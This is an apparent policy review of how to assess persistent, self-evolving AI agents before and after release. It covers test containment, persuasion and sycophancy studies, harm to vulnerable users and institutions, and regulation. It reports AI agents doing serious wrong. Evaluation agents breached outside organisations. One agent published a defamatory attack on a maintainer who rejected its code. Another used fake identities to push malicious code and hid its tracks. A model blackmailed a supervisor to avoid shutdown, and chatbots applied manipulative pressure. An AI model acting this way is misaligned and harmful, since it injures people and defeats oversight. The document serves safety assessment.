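Repeated testing can make results harder to interpret. An agent that fails ten tests in the first round and two in the fifth may have become safer, or it may have learned what the tests look like. Using disposable copies keeps the tests out of the original's memory, but if the developer later trains the model on records that include the tests, the next version could still learn to recognise them. Testers should keep those records out of the training data and hold back some tests until the final round. They can also compare the agent's decisions in tests with its decisions on similar jobs in real use. A large gap would be a warning sign,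 though it might only mean that the real jobs were harder.

### Containing the test

The planting stage deliberately makes an agent less safe, and a realistic test gives it the means to cause harm. If the test's containment is faulty, the review can cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

Agents under evaluation attacked outside organisations more than once in 2026. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

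These incidents show that a review needs its own containment plan. The plan has to separate agents from each other as well as from the internet, and people outside the enclosure have to be able to stop every run. Poor separation also undermines the statistics, because 1,200 agents that exchange messages can't be counted as independent trials. The incidents don't show that the agents had changed themselves in a lasting way, and Chen and colleagues note that self-evolution need not have caused the Hugging Face attack.

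In the Hugging Face case, the agents had a narrow goal, but it didn't determine which ways of reaching it were acceptable. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest including some tasks that an agent can't complete, and others that it could complete only with extra permission. Testers would measure how often the agent stops or asks when it should, and how often it gives up on work that it could properly do. For example, an expenses assistant might receive a claim for a closed budget. It should tell the user that the budget is closed rather than find a way to reopen it. Chen and colleagues accept that an option to stop might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

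Testers also need to clean up after a test, since restarting the agent doesn't clear what it has saved. Lin and colleagues point out that if the agent has trained its own model, nobody can precisely reverse the change to the parameters. In a case study of a Hermes agent, all 40 harmful items they introduced persisted, and the built-in scanner blocked only one. Restoring the frozen starting version is therefore safer than repairing the tested one, as long as nothing from the test has reached a shared library or another agent.

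Containment makes a test less realistic, and an agent may find an artificial environment easier to recognise. Testers can reduce these problems by building convincing imitations of outside services, but an imitation claims portal, for example, will contain only the faults and temptations that its designers thought of.

### What limited use can add

Some failures may appear only when an agent does real work, like the misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its long-horizon model. The company decided to start monitoring whole runs, which suggests that its earlier checks examined stretches of work that were too short, since a long run can go wrong even when each step looks reasonable.

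Monitoring a persistent agent one run at a time may miss problems that develop across runs, even if each run is checked in full. The expenses assistant could save a bad rule on Monday and apply it on Friday, in two runs that both look normal. Monitoring would have to connect the two runs, using a record of which memory or skill affected which action.

Limited use also changes a self-evolving agent. After a month inside the company, the assistant has new memories and skills, some of them from employees who tolerated shortcuts. The developer can release the version it originally tested or retest the changed one. Releasing the changed version based on the original tests would be a mistake, even if it had caused no trouble during the month. Tests built from failures in internal use, like OpenAI's, should help catch the same problems in later models, but they are less likely to catch failures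 that take longer to develop than the period of internal use.

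## Assessing effects on vulnerable people

Internal use can also miss harm to vulnerable people, because a company's staff may include few of them. Suppose the housing association gives its chatbot a memory and lets it contact tenants about unpaid rent. One tenant has just lost his job. Over several months, he mentions that he lives alone, sleeps badly and panics at the word "eviction".

### What memory adds

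A chatbot without memory starts each conversation with no information about this tenant, but one with memory has a record of his weak points, even though nobody set out to collect one. It also contacts him every week, so if one attempt to influence him fails, it can try again the next week.

The chatbot can also adapt to what worked. Suppose it proposed a repayment plan at noon that the tenant couldn't afford, and he refused, but he accepted the plan after an 11 p.m. message that mentioned eviction. An update mechanism that counts signed plans as success will keep the late message. The simulated customer service agent learned to hand out refunds in much the same way.

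Reviewers need to distinguish persuasion, harmful manipulation and dependence. Persuasion changes what someone believes or does, and it is often legitimate, as when the chatbot explains the rules for a benefit and convinces the tenant to claim it. Harmful manipulation changes beliefs or actions by deceiving someone or exploiting a weakness, and it harms that person or others. The 11 p.m. message fits that description. Dependence can develop without the agent changing the tenant's mind about anything, if he relies on the chatbot so much that he stops ringing his debt adviser or his sister.

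### Persuasion

Persuasion is the easiest of the three to measure. Testers randomly assign people to talk to the agent or to have a neutral conversation, and ask for their views before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' views afterwards, adjusted for their starting views.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes. The AI shifted their ratings about 13 points more than a neutral chat did.

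| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Coaching them against the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the team made it write messages of human length at human speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. False claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. A reviewer should count false claims separately, because an agent can get a high persuasion score by inventing facts.

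In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

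A persistent agent could repeat the conversation before its effect wore off, but the team did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The AI also had no information about its partners from earlier contact. The participants were ordinary online survey takers, so the study doesn't show how strongly an agent could influence someone in a crisis. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

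### Manipulation and flattery

Measuring manipulation requires evidence of how the agent changed someone's mind and whether the change did harm. One possible test gives two copies of the chatbot the same memory of a tenant, except that one copy has the note about eviction and the other has a neutral note of the same length. Both then propose the same repayment plan. Testers count how often each copy uses threats, false claims or badly timed pressure:

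D = p(pressure | weak point in memory) − p(pressure | neutral note)

If the chatbot applied pressure in 24 of 200 conversations with the weak point and 6 of 200 without it, D would be 12% − 3%, or 9 percentage points. The neutral note controls for the effect of adding text. Testers would repeat the comparison after the chatbot had learned from real conversations. D would also be zero if the chatbot pressured all users at the same rate, so testers need to check both rates too.

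Researchers have studied sycophancy much more than deliberate pressure. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it should not. It isn't always manipulation, but it can exploit a person's wish to be right. There is good evidence that giving a model information about its user often increases sycophancy.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks, each asking it an average of 90 questions. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this history. A memory profile of the user raised sycophantic agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, although Llama became more agreeable when given the conversations themselves.

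*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that used invented users. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages that invited a model to agree, and recorded when agreement would be wrong. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

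The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, so a reviewer has to test memory in the position where the real agent inserts it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, who may be the people who most need correction, compared with 14.0% from the most open users.

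Personalisation doesn't always make a model more deferential. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) added randomly generated personal details to prompts for nine models. The models became more emotionally accommodating, but the effect on their independence of judgement depended on their role.

An agent with memory can also wrongly confirm events that its memory doesn't contain. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions that test for this. A tenant with dementia might insist that the chatbot had cancelled his rent last week. If the chatbot agreed, he could be left with a debt he didn't know about.

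### Dependence

Dependence develops over time, but some of the best-known evidence comes from single conversations. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

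People whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people whose model disapproved, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the model. This is good evidence that flattery can distort judgement, but intending to return after one conversation isn't dependence in the ordinary sense. The experiments had no neutral model for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproval.

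In the three-week main trial of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those who used AI had 12 conversations about personal problems. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were also more inclined to treat the AI as an alternative to friends and family for advice.

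Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The team found no significant difference in time spent with other people, and no difference in emotional well-being between the AI styles. The effects were no stronger among people with weaker social ties. The AI forgot each conversation when it ended, so the trial did not test the effects of memory that lasts across conversations.

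*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one, and gave some versions access to earlier chats. This memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI.

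On average, the relationship-seeking versions left people 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended than the versions that avoided a relationship did. Over the month, people found the relationship-seeking AI less engaging but became more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A developer who tracked only satisfaction would have missed the growing attachment.

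A smaller trial gave less cause for concern. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games each day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

It is also uncertain whether people's approval teaches models to flatter. Cheng and colleagues argue that it probably already has, because participants rated flattering answers more highly. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for agreeable answers, often when the user was right.

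The effect was clearer when the researchers trained a small model with an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge was told to reward values such as supportiveness, compared with 36.9% when it was told to reward the opposite. The gap grew steadily during training. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so its size isn't typical, but a reviewer should still find out how a self-evolving agent's success is measured.

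### The people missing from the trials

Neither of the two large trials recruited people because they were vulnerable. *Beyond Her* (2026) looked at vulnerable users over time and reports that nearly 44% of those who used role-play companions had lower and less stable moods during and after use. For people in mild distress, the benefits mostly lasted less than a day, and a decline followed. The companions may not have caused these changes, since distressed people may have more volatile moods anyway and may turn to a companion when they feel worse.

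The conversations in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) show the same difficulty. One participant told an AI that she was sad to be confiding in it because "it feels like I have no one else". The AI might have been making her isolation worse or giving her the only relief she had from it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on AI companions as mixed. It also cites data suggesting that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial the size of Kirk's would include one or two such people.

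A larger general trial wouldn't easily solve this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, a trial needs about

n ≈ 16/d²

people in each. For an effect as small as those in Ibrahim's trial, with d = 0.2, that is 400 vulnerable people in each group. If 5% of the public were vulnerable in the relevant way, researchers who recruited at random would need 16,000 participants. Recruiting vulnerable people directly would be far more efficient, but it would be wrong to give them an agent that testers already suspect is harmful.

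Reviewers could start with simulated users. *CoMPASS* (2026) uses conversations in which a user withdraws from other people and comes to depend almost entirely on a chatbot. It measures whether the chatbot encourages this. The user's behaviour is deliberately extreme, so a good result doesn't rule out subtler harm. But an agent that fails should not go on to a trial with people.

An agent that passes could then be tried with informed volunteers, with clinicians monitoring them and a rule for stopping early. The trial would measure distress when the agent is unavailable, contact with other people, and whether users can still manage without it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that long use of automated systems weakens the skills people need to check them. The tenant might become unable to answer a benefits letter alone, even if he felt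 no attachment to the chatbot.

### What the law requires before launch

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The prohibition applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion does not have to be intentional. The Act's recitals add that harm can accumulate over time, which is relevant to a persistent agent that does little damage in any single conversation.

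The European Commission's non-binding guidelines would help the tenant in one respect, because they count temporary unemployment and heavy debt as specific economic situations. They don't count loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness might still be illegal under Article 5's separate ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques, but that would require proof of such a technique. This gap is important because companion services attract many lonely people.

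Breaching Article 5's prohibitions can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover, but the article doesn't require an assessment before launch. A separate part of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and the voluntary code of practice for those providers lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. However, the code is concerned with large-scale harm, and the duty falls on the model's provider, not normally on the housing association that added the memory.

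China comes closer to requiring a review before launch. Its rules on human-like interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. Under the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, a provider would have to carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial regulator if:

- it launched a human-like interaction service or added such functions to an existing one;
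- new technology substantially changed the service;
- the service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service might harm national security, the public interest or people's rights, or lacked the required safeguards;
- the national regulator specified some other circumstance.

These triggers come from the draft, and the adopted rules may differ. The draft is still a useful model because it calls for assessment both at launch and after some later changes. But an agent that gradually learned to exploit its users might not set off any of the first three triggers. The assessment would also cover users' ages, hours of use and complaints, which a provider can't know before anyone has used the service.

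California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, so the rent chatbot would probably fall outside it. A companion chatbot may talk to users only if its operator has a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

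The protocol must exist before the service can operate, but SB 243 doesn't require anyone to test whether the chatbot makes people dependent. Operators must begin annual reports to the state in July 2027, and people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Telling users that they are talking to an AI may also protect them less than it seems to. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but flattery affected their judgement just as much.

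### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers' frameworks can require tests before release, but the companies write these rules themselves. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably result. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and it called its approach to this risk exploratory.

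The definition can cover repeated contact because it refers to change "over the course of interactions". But it concerns misuse, and the rent chatbot could exploit tenants without anyone intending it to. Harm to a few hundred tenants would also probably be too small to count.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as a tracked risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version removed it. Tracked risks now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse, and argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society.

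The results from Hackenburg's team support part of that reasoning. Persuasion is measurable, and AI can now do it better than trained experts, so it is worth tracking. But most of the effect disappeared within months, so the harm from one conversation may be neither instantaneous nor permanent. That fading is less reassuring when an agent talks to the same person every day.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such a test is closer to what the tenant needs than a threshold for mass persuasion, but it is company policy rather than a legal duty.

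Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require sycophancy audits before release, using measures like theirs. Auditors would have to test the model with a realistic memory of its user.

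## Assessing effects on institutions

Even a test with a realistic memory of each user would miss harm to the organisations that an agent deals with on the user's behalf. Suppose the tenant who lost his job has an assistant of his own, which complains to the housing association, appeals against a benefits decision and answers an eviction claim in court for him. He may well be better off, but if thousands of tenants use the same assistant, the association, the benefits office and the court have to deal with everything it sends them.

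### Where institutions are weak

An institutional vulnerability is a weak point in how an organisation works. An agent can exploit or overload one without breaking into any computer.

Unpaid reviewers are a common example. Anyone can propose a change to open-source software, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which to accept. An agent can write a change in minutes, but a person still has to read it. Other professions also rely on volunteers. According to *Actuarial Review*'s *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, volunteers write and curate the magazine and run the exams that actuaries have to pass.

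Public comment and complaint channels have to stay open to strangers, so one agent could send a hundred letters that look like the work of a hundred people. Benefits offices and courts have to meet deadlines and reply to requests, so an agent could take up much of an office's time by making every request the rules allow. Many organisations also accept whatever identity someone gives at first contact, because checking everyone would be slow. An agent that works for an institution can have the same weakness. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash accepted an impostor as its owner.

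Persistence makes these effects harder to manage. A persistent agent can keep one name for months, build a good record under it, and come back with a different argument. It can also note that an institution refused a request by telephone but granted it through a web form, and try the form first next time.

The risks to complaints, benefits and court procedures are inferences from how those procedures work. The two cases with the most detailed public accounts both involve maintainers of open-source software.

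### The agent that attacked a maintainer

On 10 March 2026, the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that an AI agent had publicly attacked a developer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh gives his own account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts that he began in February. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had already been sending the project more poor contributions than its maintainers could comfortably review. The project therefore required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change.

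An agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request under this rule. The agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects.

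The pressure failed to get the code into matplotlib, but it did have some effect on other people. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story with quotations from him that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article. Its coverage added to the false record without any further action by the agent.

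The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own work and blog often, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually told it to deal with the comment without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published. The operator also switched the agent between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did.

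The operator also published SOUL.md, the agent's standing instructions file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" if it was right. The file's few prohibitions covered obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information. The last line invited the agent to update the file as it learned who it was.

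It is unclear who wrote the most combative lines. According to daily.dev's *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?*, a summary of the Spectrum article, the agent had made its own guidelines more aggressive and added the line about not standing down. But the operator told Shambaugh that they didn't know when that line first appeared. The file contains both spelling mistakes that look human and passages that read like a model's writing. Without a dated history of the file, nobody can tell whether this was misevolution or a badly chosen configuration.

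Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent wrote it. His best evidence for autonomy is the account's activity record, which he compiled with a reader's help. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the post appeared about eight hours in. This shows that software was running the account, though an operator could still have sent it an instruction at any point. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* describes some of the coverage as too credulous.

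The case shows that an agent can make a routine refusal damaging to the person who gives it. It is weak evidence that deceptive agents can gain leverage over people, which is what Müller and colleagues cite it for. "Blackmail" is also the wrong word, because the agent published its accusations at once and never offered to withhold them.

### The question that would have caught it

A safety test of the underlying model would probably have missed this, since the agent used several models and its instructions came later. A test of OpenClaw with its default file might also have missed it, although that file already told agents to have opinions and to edit the file itself.

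The most useful check before release would have been whether the agent could publish something about a named person without anyone's approval. It could, regardless of who had written SOUL.md. A rule that held such posts for the operator to read would have applied whether the operator had configured the agent to be combative or the agent had edited the file itself. The rule would not have stopped an operator who wanted the attack. Stopping such an operator would require a way to trace the agent to its owner, and Shambaugh has called for rules on this.

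A second question is what the agent does when someone refuses its work for a reason that better work can't fix. Testers could set up an imitation software project, reject good code because an agent submitted it, and watch the agent for several days. They would need to repeat this many times, with different reasons and reviewers. Shambaugh notes that MJ Rathbun made no other attacks, so a single refusal might easily have produced a polite reply. Both questions are inferences from this case and don't come from an established review procedure.

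### False identities in a government test

The second case happened in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines advanced models for dangerous abilities, was testing seven of them on simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do.

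In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

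Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, so this proportion should not be treated as a failure rate. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The information was stored on a public website, so wiping each agent's memory between runs would not have removed it. A test of persistence therefore has to check what an agent leaves in other people's systems.

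The agents were more likely to behave this way because nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and because mistakes in some of the task instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. Some agents acted outside the permitted limits even with correct instructions. AISI can't tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it believed it was in a game, its behaviour is less worrying as a sign of intent, but the maintainer faced the same pressure either way.

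*AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists responded by warning about approvals that rest on one person's judgement. A second reviewer would help, but less so if the same fake supporters could persuade both reviewers.

In a separate incident, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, so public services face such agents, as software projects do.

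### Swarms and democratic processes

MJ Rathbun was one agent with one name. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper in *Science*, considers what thousands of agents could do under a single operator. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

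Persistence is important to the argument. Earlier influence campaigns were often short, and detectors could catch accounts that posted the same things at the same times. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarm agents to stay in a community for long periods, write in its style and slowly shift what its members consider normal. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm could fake that agreement. It could also spread doubts about courts, electoral commissions or statistics offices until postponing an election seemed acceptable. Personal abuse adapted to each target's responses could drive officials and journalists out of public life.

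False agreement does most damage where an institution counts opinions. Suppose an office receives n comments and treats them as a sample of public opinion. If any two comments have a correlation of ρ, the sample is only as informative about average opinion as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent comments. With 1,000 comments and ρ = 0.1, that is about ten. The formula leaves out the larger problem, which is that an operator would also push the average in one direction.

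The size of the effect is very uncertain. The *Science* paper calls its claims conditional and cites a study of Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter. The study found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and it found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper responds that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that people ran it by hand, which AI could do faster and more cheaply. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a cheaper campaign would change more minds. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, found that people used generative AI to fake events in the 2024 elections less than researchers had expected, although they used it for many other political purposes. In experiments, one-to-one persuasion by AI has strong effects, but they mostly fade within months.

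More recently, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. Their paper deals with African countries, where partial internet access limits a swarm's direct reach. An estimated 36% of people in the region were online in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But those online include many journalists, politicians and civil servants, who could mistake false agreement on social media for national opinion. In that case, a swarm could influence a decision while persuading hardly any voters. It could also slow down a consultation without persuading anyone, because staff would still have to read the comments it submitted.

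Most of the remedies in the *Science* paper, such as continuous detection of coordinated accounts and a network of observatories to share evidence, apply after release and fall to platforms and governments. The main one for developers is to submit advanced models to standardised persuasion "stress-tests". The paper doesn't specify what result should stop a release. Such a test could show what a model makes possible, but people who build a swarm from openly available models would have no reason to submit the swarm for review.

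### What an assessment could contain

AISI's incident is a good reason to test agents on simulated institutions, because the real maintainer never agreed to take part. Researchers have already built some of what this would need. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* used a simulated workplace with fictional people, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without being asked, attacked software supply chains (software that other people's systems depend on). It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

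Schroeder and colleagues also propose simulated communities. Researchers would place AI agents in an artificial social network that copies a real platform's connections and ranking rules, then use it to test detectors. TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* describes a working system like this, in which testers can change the moderation or ranking and see whether a campaign still reaches people. It is meant for testing defences, but a reviewer could reuse the design to find out whether an ordinary agent starts to behave like part of a campaign.

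Judging from the cases, testers could extend this work by simulating a complaints desk, benefits office or court registry. The tenant's assistant might spend three simulated months dealing with clerks who sometimes refuse valid requests and sometimes grant invalid ones. A second copy would do the same work but lose its memory after every session. If only the first copy learned to avoid careful clerks, its persistent memory would be the likely cause. For each copy, testers would count contacts after a final refusal, identities used and false statements. Because of what happened at AISI, they would also run some agents in an office where earlier agents had left notes or accounts. Simulated clerks may give in more or less easily than real ones, so the results would be better for comparing versions of an agent than for predicting harm.

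Limits on volume are also an inference. They are necessary because a test of one assistant says little about the total load:

staff hours per week = users × submissions per user per week × hours per submission

If an assistant has 5,000 users and files only one complaint for each of them every ten weeks, and each complaint takes half an hour of staff time, it creates 250 hours of work a week, enough for about seven full-time staff. Many of those complaints may be justified and come from people who could not have written them alone, so a low cap would be unfair to them. It might be better to limit repetition by making the assistant stop after a final refusal until its user decides to appeal. The count of repeated complaints would have to cover all sessions and channels, and the assistant must not be able to edit it.

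The developer could restrict each agent to one name per institution and make it disclose that it is an AI acting for someone. This measure is also an inference, but it is close to existing proposals. Shambaugh wants agents to be identifiable and their owners traceable. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name rules can endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and suggest letting people post anonymously after a private check. The same arrangement could let a court or platform find an agent's operator without publishing the operator's name.

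Finally, the developer could consult the affected institutions before release, which is another inference from the cases. The matplotlib maintainers could have explained that they had set the task aside to teach a newcomer who might stay, and that Shambaugh had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to make the change himself. Even perfect code from an agent would have defeated that purpose, and no test of code quality would reveal this. A benefits office could likewise say which of its forms already has a backlog. But consultation takes up the time of the people the review is meant to protect, and developers should pay any volunteers they consult.

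## Approving later changes in advance

A developer and a benefits office can agree on limits for an agent before release, but a month later the agent may have skills they never discussed. Medical regulators faced a milder version of this problem when manufacturers wanted to keep retraining the AI models in their devices. The United States responded with the predetermined change control plan.

### Change control plans for medical devices

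The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many medical devices before they are sold. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. A December 2022 law lets a manufacturer instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

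The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It isn't binding, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that an authorised plan becomes part of the device's description, so the manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly.

A plan has three parts, which the FDA's 2024 edition illustrates with invented devices. One device is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

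- The description of modifications lists each planned change. For the monitor, the change is fewer false alarms, while its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original. The manufacturer also states how often it will make changes, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital gets the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.
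- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and leaves the change out.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and what they add up to.

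The protocol compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. If it compared each version only with the previous one, a monitor that lost one point of sensitivity at each of ten updates might pass every comparison and still end up ten points below the original.

In one of the FDA's scenarios, the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can offer this feature, because the plan doesn't list prediction and none of its tests covers it. A listed change can also need a new submission. The maker of hypothetical ventilator software retrains it as planned, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol, so the authorisation doesn't cover the update.

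Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has an authorised plan for later changes. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the protocol required checking that the update was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

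Fibresolve performs one task, doctors can establish the right answer by other means, and its model stays fixed between updates. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported in December 2024 that all AI devices then on the US market were "locked" in this way. The FDA will consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on those updates. But the agency's precedents come from devices that don't learn while in use.

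### Europe's exception and aviation's caution

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that undergoes a "substantial modification" will need a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

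Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to assess claims, which the Act treats as high-risk. The provider might document that the agent can learn a better order for its questions. If the agent later did so, no new assessment would be necessary. If it learned to reject claims from people who answered slowly, the documentation wouldn't cover the change, which would probably affect compliance.
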